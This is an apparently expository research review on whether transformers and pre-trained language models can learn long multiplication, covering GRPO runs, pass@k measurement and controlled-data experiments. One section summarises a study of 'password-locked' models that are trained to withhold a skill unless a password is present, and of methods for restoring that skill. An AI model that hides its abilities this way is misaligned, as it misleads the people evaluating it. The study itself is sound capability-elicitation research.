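Bai and colleagues trained their failed network for 60 passes through the same problems that the successful one learned in 13. The successful network's early examples were longer because they included written steps, but the failed network still trained on more than twice as many tokens. Someone who saw only the failed run would have concluded that a two-layer transformer can't learn the task.

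Comparing studies also shows that failure after heavy training is weak evidence that an architecture can't do a task, unless researchers have varied the data, the format and the schedule. Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on 90 million products, and it failed on 3-digit numbers. Shen and colleagues trained a much smaller network on the same number of examples (300 passes over 300,000 problems), and it multiplied 5-digit numbers perfectly. The difference lay in the mix of problems, the added zeros and the order of the digits.

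The number of examples a model needs is also a poor measure of what it already knew. A model might need few examples because it already has most of the skill or because the examples are well designed. The two runs on 9-digit numbers used different random seeds but started from the same pre-trained weights and used the same data and schedule, so their opposite results can't reflect a difference in what the model already knew.

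### What this implies for large pre-trained models

Bai and colleagues trained networks with no prior knowledge, so whatever those networks learned about multiplication came from the training. Gradually removing the written steps can therefore teach a network to answer 4-digit problems directly, and the method's success with GPT-2 on 4-digit problems is not evidence that GPT-2 had a latent skill. Nobody has run the same control for the 9-digit result, which used a larger network and ten times as many problems.

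Pre-training may still have helped. When trained on answers alone, GPT-2 got 29% of 4-digit products right with 12 layers, 76% with 24 and 34% with 36. The networks that started from random weights got about 1%. But GPT-2 was also trained on ten times as many problems, and its accuracy did not rise steadily with size, which suggests that chance played a part.

The failed runs are harder to apply to a large model, which might already have learned the dependencies that Bai and colleagues' network never learned. Goat's base model probably hadn't learned them, since its accuracy stayed at zero without written steps, but a better set of examples might still have taught it to answer directly.

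Some large models, such as Qwen3.5-397B, do learn to answer 4-digit problems directly. Qwen3.5-397B has thousands of times as many weights as the networks in most of these experiments. Its training data presumably included easy problems, hard problems and worked solutions, any of which might have kept it from getting stuck. Researchers could test whether it uses a similar method by looking for column totals in its hidden states and checking whether changing them changes the answer.

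## Reinforcement learning on multiplication

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives a model multiplication problems and checks only its final answers. Unlike fine-tuning on worked examples, it doesn't show the model how to multiply, so any method the model ends up using must come from its own attempts. It therefore seems to be a better test of what the model could already do, but mainly early in training, because the model changes a little after every batch of attempts. After thousands of batches, it may write solutions that the original model would almost never have produced.

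### GRPO on one product

Most of the experiments on multiplication use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced and later used to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In *An Improved Post-Training Framework for Small Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of California, Los Angeles, Tattersall (2026) explains GRPO with the product 47 × 92 = 4324.

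The model writes a group of eight attempts at the problem, sampling its tokens so that the attempts differ. A program compares each final answer with 4324 and gives a reward of +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. GRPO then works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the group as a whole, which is called its advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards),

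where *r*ᵢ is the reward for attempt *i*. If three of the eight attempts are right, the mean reward is −0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.97. Each right attempt has an advantage of 1.29 and each wrong one −0.77.

Finally, training changes the weights to make every token in the right attempts more probable and every token in the wrong ones less probable. GRPO limits how far one update can change these probabilities. It usually adds a penalty that grows as the model diverges from its original version.

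Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so if an attempt has nine correct steps and one error, training makes all ten steps less probable. Over many groups this effect tends to average out, because correct steps appear more often in attempts that end with the right answer.

A correct attempt gets a larger advantage when fewer attempts in its group are correct. If only one of eight is right, its advantage is 2.65, about twice as large as when three are right. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

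### When every attempt fails

If a model gets 1% of its attempts right, a group of eight attempts has a 7.7% chance of containing at least one success. In a run of 12,000 problems, about as many as Tattersall used, roughly 930 groups would contain a success. If the success rate were one in a million, only one group in 125,000 would, and the whole run would have a 9% chance of producing any success.

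*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that GRPO raises a model's probability of success above the starting model's. In practice, the model has to succeed sometimes for this to work. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons about this kind of training, describes a run in which the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps because the model failed every attempt.

More elaborate algorithms don't necessarily help. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four methods, including a variant of GRPO, on a task that the base model never solved. The model earned no reward with any of them, even though two of the methods estimate the value of intermediate steps and ran for about five times as long as the others. With all four methods, the model learned an easier version of the task, which it solved about 20% of the time before training.

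A few successes may not be enough, either. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small models on text puzzles in which the best action was sometimes one the model rarely tried. A run had a 10% chance of learning the rare action if 10 of its groups were expected to contain a success with it, a 50% chance if about 35 were, and a 90% chance if 80 were. These thresholds depend on the puzzles and the training settings, so they may differ for multiplication. When successes were too rare, training made the action even rarer, because it kept rewarding the usual one. But with four or eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned an action that no run had learned before. A failed run is therefore weak evidence that a model can't learn something, unless we know how often the model could have been expected to succeed.

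### TinyZero

*TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a software project released in January 2025, was an early attempt to apply DeepSeek's approach to multiplication. It used reinforcement learning to train base models on multiplication and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

In his announcement of the project, Jiayi Pan wrote that the model trained on multiplication learned to break products up using the distributive law, as in 47 × 92 = 47 × 90 + 47 × 2. The project page doesn't give the model's accuracy before or after training, or the length of the numbers. According to the page, a base model with 3 billion weights learned to search for solutions and check them, and readers could see this for themselves for under $30. That cost probably doesn't refer to multiplication, since Countdown requires searching and checking and is the only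 task the page has instructions for running.

None of this has been peer-reviewed, and the project page mentions only a forthcoming paper. Even if the claim about the distributive law is right, it doesn't show that the model discovered the method, because the method is common in school textbooks and language models could already outline it in 2022. According to the project page, a smaller model, with half a billion weights, failed to learn to reason on Countdown. That fits the idea that the training needs some existing ability to build on.

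### Tattersall's five runs

Tattersall started with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion weights that had already been trained on a lot of mathematical text and trained to follow instructions. Tattersall then trained LoRA matrices with 148 million weights, about a tenth as many as the model has, for 24 hours on one graphics card. Each run covered about 10,000 to 12,000 problems, with eight attempts at each and at most 1,024 tokens per attempt.

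The training problems covered all sixteen combinations of lengths from 2 to 5 digits. For testing, Tattersall used greedy decoding on 100 problems of each of five sizes, including 6 × 3 digits, which was not in the training data.

| Size | Before training | Standard GRPO | No penalty when a group has no signal | DAPO | Adaptive choice of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 digits | 89% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
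| 3 × 3 | 30% | 91% | 96% | 93% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 0% | 72% | 89% | 81% | 92% |
| 5 × 5 | 0% | 24% | 60% | 50% | 69% |
| 6 × 3 | 1% | 64% | 78% | 66% | 80% |

More than halfway through the standard run, accuracy on 4 × 4, 5 × 5 and 6 × 3 problems fell to zero before recovering. Tattersall suspected that the penalty for drifting away from the starting model caused the crash. In 58.7% of the groups, all eight attempts were right or all eight were wrong, so these groups only pulled the model back towards the starting model. Removing the penalty for those groups raised accuracy on 5 × 5 problems from 24% to 60%, and the crash did not recur.

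DAPO, ByteDance's version of GRPO, discards groups with no signal and collects new ones until it has enough for an update. It did worse here, possibly because useful groups took a long time to collect early in training. DAPO also allows larger changes to the model, and the model's attempts at hard problems soon became so long that many may have reached the token limit.

The last column comes from a run that gave the model more of the problems it could solve about half the time. If *n* of the eight attempts at a problem were right, the problem scored 1 − |2*n*/8 − 1|, which is 1 for four right answers and 0 for none or eight. Combinations of lengths with high recent scores came up more often, but every combination made up at least 2% of the problems. As the model improved, the most common combination changed from 2 × 2 to 3 × 3, then 4 × 4 and finally 5 × 5.

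Tattersall ran each version only once, with 100 problems per size, so the difference between 60% and 69% could easily be chance. The gains over the original model are too large to be chance.

A fifth run used the same adaptive method but varied the wording of the question among twenty templates. It was less accurate on nearly every test, including one that used those templates.

### New steps or fewer slips?

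Only a small part of the gain came from learning to present answers properly. Before training, the model failed to give a readable answer to 16% of 3 × 3 problems and 21% of 4 × 4 problems. Even if all of those answers had been readable and correct, its scores would have been only 46% and 21%.

Fewer slips can't explain all of the rest of the improvement. The original model got 89% of 2 × 2 problems right. If it had followed the same procedure on longer problems, with the same error rate per step, it would have got about 77% of 3 × 3 problems and 63% of 4 × 4 problems right, but it got 30% and 0%. When asked for 27953 × 68959, it wrote that it would use the distributive law, but it did no calculation and answered with a long string of round numbers joined by plus signs.

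Before training, the model failed to carry out any procedure for 27953 × 68959. After the standard run, it used a sound one. It split 68959 into 60000 + 8000 + 900 + 50 + 9, worked out five partial products and added them one at a time. All its additions were right. Its only mistake was computing 27953 × 9 as 241577 instead of 251577, which it repeated in the partial product for 900.

The model from the adaptive run avoided multiplying by 9 altogether. Its working, slightly shortened, was:

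```
27953 × 68959 = 27953 × 68950 + 27953 × 9

27953 × 68950 = 27953 × 70000 − 27953 × 1050
              = 1956710000 − 29350650
              = 1927359350

27953 × 9     = 279530 − 27953
              = 251577

1927359350 + 251577 = 1927610927
```

Tattersall calls this a brilliant solution and notes that the prompt never showed the model how to use subtraction in this way. But rounding up and subtracting is a common trick in mental arithmetic. The model also began to format its working like a mathematics paper without being asked. Tattersall suggests that the model may have drawn on mathematical text from its earlier training, and that could explain the subtraction too.

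The prompt showed the model how to split a product with the example 12 × 2 = 10 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 24. Without this example, the original model rarely split anything and got all but the simplest problems wrong. After the adaptive run, the model did almost as well with a new prompt that contained no example. Training had evidently stored the method that the prompt had supplied in the weights.

The model's score of 80% on 6 × 3 problems is good evidence that it could apply the method to a length it had not practised. The score is weaker evidence that the model could do longer calculations, because a 6 × 3 problem requires multiplying 18 pairs of digits, compared with 25 for the 5 × 5 problems in the training data.

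### Training on one length or several

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, trained the same starting model with GRPO, but in some runs used problems of only one length. The model passed 90% accuracy within 100 updates when it was trained and tested only on 3-digit numbers, and likewise for 4-digit numbers. Its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 updates when it was trained only on 5-digit numbers.

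The 4-digit result helps explain Tattersall's table, where the same model started at 0% on 4 × 4 problems. GRPO can't learn from groups of answers that are all wrong, so in Huang and colleagues' run the model must have solved some 4-digit problems when it sampled its answers. A model can do that and still score zero on 100 problems with greedy decoding. The two experiments also used different settings and possibly different prompts, so the starting success rates may have differed.

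Huang and colleagues then mixed problems of different lengths. When the lengths were close together, such as every length from 3 to 9 digits, the model learned them from shortest to longest. Accuracy on each length began rising quickly soon after accuracy on the previous length had risen substantially, and even the longest problems reached a non-trivial accuracy. When the gaps were wide, as with 3, 6 and 9 digits, progress stalled for long periods and accuracy on the longest problems stayed at zero.

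A larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, could learn from 4-digit, 5-digit or 6-digit problems alone. After training on one length, it also improved on others, from 3 digits up to 9, but its accuracy dropped sharply on much longer numbers.

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, found a similar need for well-chosen problems when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on multiplication. One version of the training made the numbers longer whenever the model reached 90% accuracy at the current hardest level, while three others kept the range of difficulty fixed. With the easiest fixed range, the model soon solved every problem and stopped learning. With the widest, the model made both right and wrong attempts on only a small share of problems, and it learned slowly. The adaptive version did about as well as, or better than, a fixed range chosen to match the test.

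### Countdown puzzles that need multiplication

*GRPO, SFT, and teaching reasoning through arithmetic*, a 2026 blog post, describes a run in which GRPO made Qwen2.5-3B stop multiplying. The model had not been fine-tuned before the run. The task was Countdown, so the run is only minor evidence about long multiplication, but the author measured pass@k before and after training.

| Puzzles | pass@10 before | pass@10 after |
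|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction only, three numbers | 73.4% | 98.9% |
| Addition and subtraction only, four numbers | 21.4% | 85.7% |
| Multiplication or division needed, three numbers | 13.5% | 0.0% |
| Multiplication or division needed, four numbers | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Before training, 22% of attempts at puzzles of the last two types included a multiplication or division, but after 200 rounds none did. In most groups of four attempts at these puzzles, no attempt earned the reward for a correct answer, while attempts without multiplication kept earning rewards on the puzzles that needed only addition and subtraction. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found the same pattern with rare actions.

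The author then fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 worked solutions that used multiplication or division, which raised pass@10 to 36.5% on the three-number puzzles that required those operations. Another round of GRPO brought pass@10 back to zero. The author concludes that GRPO "sharpens, it does not teach" and that the model lost the ability to multiply. The second claim goes too far, because the model stopped trying multiplication in these puzzles, but the author didn't test whether it could still work out 13 × 10 when asked.

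### pass@k as a test of what was there before

If a base model can solve a problem in some of its attempts, reinforcement learning may only make correct solutions more frequent. Measuring pass@k before training would show whether the model could already produce them. None of the reports on long multiplication experiments includes this measurement.

| Experiment | pass@k before training | Source of the gain | Longer numbers |
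|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero, multiplication | Not reported | Splitting products, according to Pan | Not reported |
| Tattersall | Not measured, greedy decoding only | Written steps and fewer slips | 80% on 6 × 3 digits |
| Huang and colleagues | Not measured, greedy decoding only | Not separated | Some improvement up to 9 digits, then a sharp drop |
| Zeng and colleagues | Not reported | Not separated | Not tested separately |
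| Countdown blog post | Measured for *k* up to 10 | Readable answers and better search | Not applicable |

A greedy score is a poor substitute for sampling a model many times. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight reasoning models 32 attempts at each of a set of addition and multiplication problems with numbers of up to ten digits. Models with similar accuracy on the first attempt could differ greatly in how many problems they solved at least once. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, GRPO raised greedy accuracy on multiplication from about 0% to 100% in models already trained from scratch on worked multiplications.

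Results from other kinds of mathematics support the view that reinforcement learning mostly elicits abilities a model already has. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after training on a range of benchmarks and reports that all the reasoning paths of the trained models already existed in the base models. The trained models could no longer solve some problems that the base models had occasionally solved.

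*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) found a similar pattern on MATH, a set of competition problems. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B solved 54.9% of the test problems in a single attempt and 95.8% at least once in 256 attempts. Training raised the single-attempt rate, but the 256-attempt rate stayed level or fell slightly.

If multiplication worked the same way, Tattersall's original model would have had a low success rate on 5 × 5 problems that training then raised. A success rate of 1% would give a pass@256 of 92%, higher than the trained model's 69% in one attempt. That would be good reason to say that training made an existing skill reliable. The evidence would be stronger than for competition problems, many of which have short answers that a model can guess.

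A low pass@256 would be harder to interpret, because a model that had a procedure but got one step in five wrong would also almost always fail.

### How small gains can add up

The main reply to the elicitation view is that GRPO can improve the model's steps on easier problems until the model starts to solve hard ones, so it doesn't have to find a complete solution to a hard problem at the start.

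Suppose a model multiplies by the school method, and each step has the same chance of being right regardless of how long the numbers are. Multiplying two 2-digit numbers takes about 8 steps, and multiplying two 5-digit numbers takes about 50. The table shows how often a group of eight attempts would contain at least one right answer.

| Accuracy per step | 2 × 2 digits | 3 × 3 | 4 × 4 | 5 × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
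| 80% | 77% | 14% | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| 95% | Over 99% | 98% | 82% | 47% |

In a run on 5-digit problems alone, a model with 80% accuracy per step would almost never get a right answer. If the run included shorter problems, the model could learn from those, and once its accuracy per step reached 95%, nearly half of the groups for 5-digit problems would contain a right answer. The trained model could then solve problems that the original model would almost never have got right.

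Huang and colleagues derive a more precise version for a simplified transformer that carries out a chain of *L* operations. The strength of the training signal is proportional to

Δᴸ(1 − Δ),

where Δ is close to the model's accuracy per step. As Δ rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the signal from an 8-step problem hardly changes, but the signal from a 50-step problem becomes more than a thousand times as strong. The long problems start to teach the model while the short ones are still useful, so progress passes from one length to the next. If the gap between lengths is too wide, the short problems are almost completely solved before the long ones produce any signal, and training stalls.

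The analysis assumes that the model can already do each operation and only has to learn which comes next. It therefore describes how reinforcement learning could combine known operations into a procedure, not how it could teach single-digit products or carrying. Huang and colleagues also show that fine-tuning on worked steps can succeed at lengths where reinforcement learning alone gets stuck, because the model gets feedback on every step rather than only on the answer.

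Rewarding partial success can also help a model start learning tasks it never solves. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used programming tasks that a model had failed in repeated attempts. Training first rewarded the model for the share of tests that its program passed. This raised the rate of complete solutions only slightly, to less than 1%, but that was enough for the model to learn in a second stage that rewarded only complete solutions. After a long plateau, accuracy jumped, and pass@k rose by nearly 100 percentage points. For multiplication, the equivalent might be to reward each correct digit, though that would also reward estimating.

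GRPO can reinforce only what a model has written, but what the model learns from one problem can change its behaviour on others. In one of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' runs, the model never tried the rare action on one type of puzzle during training, yet it learned to use that action there from its successes on other types.

For long multiplication, the best evidence for this reply comes from comparing Huang and colleagues' runs. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct learned nothing when trained only on 5-digit problems, so it must have solved none of them or too few to learn from. It did learn to solve them when the training included shorter problems. It would be misleading to say that this training elicited a 5-digit skill, because the model could hardly ever have solved such a problem before. But the model could learn from the shorter problems only because it could already solve some of them. Reinforcement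 learning most likely made a method that sometimes worked on short numbers reliable enough to use on longer ones.

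## Experiments where the model's prior knowledge is controlled

Most of the reinforcement learning experiments on long multiplication started from Qwen models. As Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Echo Chamber*, Qwen's developers haven't disclosed the synthetic mathematics in its pre-training data. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Tattersall's starting model had been trained on a thousand worked multiplications or ten million.

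Researchers can control a network's prior knowledge by training it from random weights. Tsilivis and colleagues did this for multiplication in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*. They trained networks on mixtures of problems with worked solutions and problems with only the answers, in known proportions, and then applied reinforcement learning.

### A known share of worked examples

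The networks had the same design as GPT-2, with 124 million weights that started at random values. Tsilivis and colleagues made a training set of 808,000 problems for each of three sizes: 4 × 4, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 digits. A chosen share of the examples included the steps of the school method, and the rest gave only question and answer. The two forms look like this for 2365 × 4347, although the real examples have their digits in reverse order.

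```
With steps:
2365 × 4347 = 16555 + 94600
            = 111155 + 709500
            = 820655 + 9460000
            = 10280655

Answer only:
2365 × 4347 = 10280655
```

In both forms a marker comes just before the answer. In the answer-only form, the marker is therefore the first thing after the question.

Tsilivis and colleagues trained the networks to predict the next token in these examples, with 15 passes through the data for 4-digit numbers and 50 for the longer ones. They ran each version with three random seeds. At various points they switched to GRPO, with four attempts per problem, and rewarded only correct final answers.

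### Greedy and sampled accuracy

When every example included steps, the networks quickly learned to multiply by writing out the steps. When only 10% or 25% of examples included them, accuracy under greedy decoding stayed near zero throughout this first stage, though in some runs accuracy under ordinary sampling suddenly jumped to about the share of worked examples.

The jump makes sense because a network trained to predict text learns to match the frequencies in that text. If a quarter of the examples show the working before the answer, the network does the same about a quarter of the time. Once it has learned the steps, nearly all of those attempts are right. In the other attempts, it answers directly and has to guess. Tsilivis and colleagues put the chance of correctly guessing the product of two 5-digit numbers at one in ten billion.

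The first token after the question is either the answer marker, with a probability of 0.75, or the first digit of the working. Greedy decoding always picks the marker, so the network guesses every time and its worked attempts never appear. By this reasoning, greedy accuracy should change once more than half of the training examples are worked, and networks trained near that share did behave unstably.

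The table shows what to expect from a network that has learned the steps.

| Share with steps | Worked examples | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80,800 | Near 0% | About 10% | 57% |
| 25% | 202,000 | Near 0% | About 25% | 90% |
| 50% | 404,000 | Unstable | About 50% | 99.6% |
| 100% | 808,000 | Near 100% | Near 100% | Near 100% |

With 25% worked examples, a network that scores near zero under greedy decoding would solve about 90% of problems at least once in eight attempts.

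### What reinforcement learning changed

GRPO rapidly raised greedy accuracy from about 0% to about 100%, and the networks' answers became longer. This stage took about three and a half hours on one graphics card, compared with 21 to 38 hours for the earlier training on 5-digit and 7-digit numbers.

At a sampled accuracy of 25%, about 68% of groups of four attempts contain at least one right answer. Nearly every right answer comes from an attempt with written steps. By rewarding those attempts, GRPO makes the token that begins the steps more probable. The network then writes out the steps and succeeds more often, until greedy decoding also begins with them. Most of the change could come from this one choice right after the question, and the network doesn't have to get better at any step of multiplication.

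Reinforcement learning failed in the hardest case, 7-digit numbers with 10% worked examples. None of the three networks had learned the steps in the first stage, although they went through about 80,800 worked examples 50 times. Networks of the same design learned 7-digit multiplication when all 808,000 examples had steps. The networks that failed may have needed a greater variety of worked examples, or the examples that gave only answers may have interfered with learning. Training a network on the 80,800 worked examples alone would help distinguish between these explanations.

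Greedy decoding before reinforcement learning would not have predicted this failure, because a 5-digit network that had learned the steps from 25% worked examples also scored near zero. Sampling would have distinguished the two, since the 5-digit network got about a quarter of its sampled attempts right.

The timing of the switch mattered too. For 4-digit numbers, reinforcement learning worked from at least one starting point at every share of worked examples, but it failed if it began too early. In some of the early failures with 50% worked examples, the network gave the right product but kept writing until it reached the length limit, so the answer counted as wrong.

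A software setting could also hide the network's ability to multiply. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and the standard program left it on while the network wrote its attempts. With dropout on, the network got nothing right even in the first round of reinforcement learning, so Tsilivis and colleagues had to turn it off before GRPO could work. Someone who looked only at the rewards might have concluded that the network had never learned to multiply.

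### Was the skill "almost absent"?

Tsilivis and colleagues remark that the capability gained through reinforcement learning appears "almost absent during pre-training" when 10% or 25% of the examples have steps. This is true of accuracy under greedy decoding, which they specify is what they mean. But the networks could already multiply some of the time, since a network that gets one in four sampled attempts right on 5-digit numbers can't be guessing.

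If users always get the greedy answer, it is reasonable to defend the remark by saying that a skill has little practical value when it never appears in a model's usual output. This defense doesn't help much in determining what reinforcement learning added, because sampling uses the same weights and gives the network no information about multiplication.

Of the four explanations for failed multiplication, an unused procedure fits these networks best. The evidence is unusually direct because the experimenters put the procedure into the training data and could then observe the networks using it. Tattersall's starting model also scored 0% on 4-digit problems under greedy decoding, which is consistent with a sampled success rate of 25% or one in a billion.

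The experiment's training data contained the whole procedure, in one layout and at the lengths used in the test, so the model had little left to learn from reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore doesn't show that all such gains come from elicitation.

### The parity theorem

To prove that this mechanism works, Tsilivis and colleagues used parity, computed as the product of *d* numbers that are each 1 or −1. The written steps are the running products. For the input −1, 1, −1, −1, they are −1, −1, 1, −1, and the last one is the answer. Researchers believe that the number of examples neural networks need to learn parity from answers alone grows exponentially with *d*, but each running product takes only one multiplication.

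The proof uses a method called STaR. The model samples solutions, keeps the right ones, trains on them and repeats the process. Suppose a share *p* of its solutions have steps and are right. The rest are guesses, and half of those are right by chance. After the wrong ones are gone, the share with steps is

*p*′ = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/2) = 2*p* / (1 + *p*).

This doubles the odds of a worked solution, *p*/(1 − *p*), in each round, so a starting share of 5% rises to 9.5%, 17.4%, 29.6% and then 45.7%.

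Greedy decoding starts to give worked solutions once their share, *p*, passes one third. The threshold is lower than for multiplication because a parity answer has no marker in front of it. A worked solution begins by copying the first input, and a bare answer matches that input half the time by chance. After writing that first value, the model continues with probability 2*p*/(1 + *p*) and stops with probability (1 − *p*)/(1 + *p*). Stopping is more likely than continuing when *p* is below one third. A model that starts at 5% therefore needs four rounds to pass the threshold.

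The theorem covers a simplified model made of linear predictors, roughly one for each position in the output. It has two parts:

- After the first stage of training, the model writes correct steps with probability close to *p*, and its greedy answers are no better than chance if *p* is below one third.
- STaR then makes its greedy answers perfect in a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of (1 − *p*)/*p*.

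A model that started with 0.1% worked solutions would need only nine rounds under the doubling rule. Total training grows polynomially with *d*, as long as worked examples aren't exponentially rare.

The same filter would work faster for long multiplication, because it would remove nearly all the guesses in one round. However, the proof assumes a reward that checks every step, whereas the reward in the multiplication experiments checked only the final answer. The linear predictors in the proof also can't compute parity directly, however long they train. Transformers can, and with 11 or 12 inputs some eventually learned to do so without reinforcement learning. With 50 inputs, their accuracy was still at chance after about ten million examples.

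### Noisy steps and competing layouts

Worked solutions on the web contain mistakes. Tsilivis and colleagues tested the effect of such mistakes on parity, though not on multiplication. In one version, each running product in the training examples had a 10% chance of being wrong, and the error carried over into later steps. With 50 inputs, such working reaches the right answer only about 50.001% of the time.

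Before reinforcement learning, the sampled answers showed no sign of the skill. Reinforcement learning still produced accurate networks under some combinations of algorithm and sampling settings, using moderately more examples than with clean data. This is probably because nine in ten of the steps in the training text were right, so the network could have learned the correct rule from them while also reproducing the mistakes when sampled.

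This is a problem for using pass@k to detect a latent skill. If a model copied a 10% error rate per step from its training text, it would almost never get a fifty-step multiplication right when sampled. But if it always took the most probable token once it had started writing out its working, it might make almost no mistakes. Tests should therefore also sample at lower temperatures, which favour the more probable tokens.

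Web text also contains solutions written in several formats. Zhao and colleagues trained models with 150 million and 1 billion weights from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical text. The mixtures included solutions to school-level problems in three formats, two in code and one in ordinary language. After reinforcement learning on similar word problems, the models wrote almost entirely in one format.

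The models usually settled on the most accurate format, but not always. In one experiment, a model wrote 62% of its solutions in one code format and 28% in another, and reinforcement learning made the second format dominant. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the first format in the pre-training data, the resulting model settled on the first format instead, even though it had been less accurate with that format before reinforcement learning. It ended up with a lower score than the first model.

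In multiplication, then, reinforcement learning might not select the most reliable layout the base model can produce. If accuracy after GRPO is disappointing, the model could have settled on a layout whose steps are too large, even if it sometimes used a better one before training.

### Models trained to withhold a skill

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) controlled prior knowledge by training models to show a skill only when the prompt contained a password. They then tried to restore the skill without using the password. Since they knew how well each model did with the password, they could measure how much of the skill came back.

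The tasks were programming, competition mathematics, multiple-choice exams, finding mistakes in code, and applying a series of simple functions to a few numbers. None of them was long multiplication, though competition mathematics involves some arithmetic, and the function task, like long multiplication, requires several steps in order.

On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice exams took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because one letter gives a model much less information than a full solution. In competition mathematics, demonstrations from one group of topics restored performance on the other topics. Poor demonstrations from a weaker model restored less, however many were used.

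Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without good demonstrations. It often worked when the model's visible attempts were good enough to earn some rewards. It did worse on competition mathematics, where the skill was in the weights but the model's visible attempts were so weak that they rarely earned a reward.

Restoring a skill with a single demonstration is close to a best case. In the function task, small networks trained from scratch to withhold the skill needed two to four times as many demonstrations as networks that learned to withhold it later. A pre-trained model's habit of answering multiplication problems directly is more like that of the networks trained from scratch, because it forms during the original training. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that their models were specifically trained in the hidden skills, which may have made those skills easier to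 restore than naturally hidden ones.

They count a model as possessing a skill if a reasonable prompt brings it out without supplying the skill itself. For example, a French–English dictionary in the prompt would spoil a test of translating French words. By that rule, Codex's success with a detailed multiplication prompt wouldn't show that it possessed the skill.

### From controlled data to web text

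Tsilivis and colleagues assume that web text contains correct, detailed demonstrations of even very hard tasks, although these are rare. This assumption is plausible for long multiplication, which appears in textbooks and homework help. But the share of multiplications that show full working is unknown and may be far below 10%. Worked examples with long numbers are probably rarer still.

Even with plain answers, web-trained models don't learn all products equally well. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022) found that a model was much more accurate at multiplying numbers that appeared often in its pre-training text than rarer ones. Familiarity with the numbers should matter less to a model with a dependable procedure.

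Worked solutions can also be harder to find by sampling. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) asked Google's PaLM-2 for the price of 16 glasses when one costs $5 and every second one costs 60% of that. Greedy decoding gave $60. When they started the reply with the tenth most probable first token, the model worked through the problem and reached the correct answer, $64.

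They then compared several ways of getting answers from Mistral-7B on school-level word problems. Greedy decoding scored 9.9%, and taking the most common answer from ten ordinary samples scored 12.9%. Accuracy rose to 25.1% when they started one reply from each of the ten most probable first tokens and combined the answers, weighting each by the model's confidence in it. Ordinary sampling helped little because the model nearly always began with a direct answer. In Tsilivis and colleagues' networks, by contrast, up to a quarter of the samples began with intermediate steps even when greedy decoding showed none.

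If a web-trained model began only one multiplication in 10,000 with correct working, its pass@8 would be about 0.08%, and a run of Tattersall's size would contain about ten successes. By the thresholds that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues measured on their puzzles, the model would have only about a 10% chance of learning from them. But starting the reply with the first line of a worked solution might reveal the skill immediately. Wang and Zhou caution that worked solutions are less common among a model's likely replies to complex artificial tasks, where the model learns more from examples in the prompt. It is unclear whether long multiplication is one of these tasks.

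Using a pre-trained model also weakens the experimenter's control. Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on word problems, only 5% of which included solution steps, and then trained it with reinforcement learning (GRPO). The model quickly matched one fine-tuned entirely on worked solutions. It then surpassed that model, producing solutions unlike the fine-tuning examples, probably by drawing on its pre-training. In another version, no fine-tuning example included steps, but reinforcement learning still succeeded from two starting points.

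Researchers can partly control for prior knowledge by choosing a task that web text hardly covers. *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (2021) fine-tuned T5, a pre-trained Google model, on 1,000 additions in each of several number bases. T5 learned bases 2, 3 and 10 easily and was only slightly less accurate in base 19, which was probably rare in its pre-training data. Pre-trained versions of T5 also needed about a tenth as many examples as randomly initialised ones to add 60-digit numbers perfectly. Pre-training therefore seems to help with arithmetic in ways other than memorising sums.

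Reinforcement learning may add more to a model's abilities when pre-training has only partly covered a task. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), which also controlled what its models learned beforehand, found that they needed some pre-training on rare contexts to generalise to them, though a small amount was enough. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning widened the range of logic puzzles that Qwen models could solve in repeated attempts. It suggests that such puzzles were rarer in pre-training than mathematics, where the gains came largely from what the base model could already do.

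Web-trained models have certainly seen single-digit products and short sums, but they may have seen few correct worked multiplications of 5-digit numbers. Researchers could remove worked multiplications from ordinary text, add back none, a thousand or a million, and pre-train a copy of a model on each version. Sampling each copy before reinforcement learning, at several temperatures and with the first step supplied, would show how many worked examples a model needs before it has a procedure that reinforcement learning can strengthen.

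## How much training was needed, and what the amount can show

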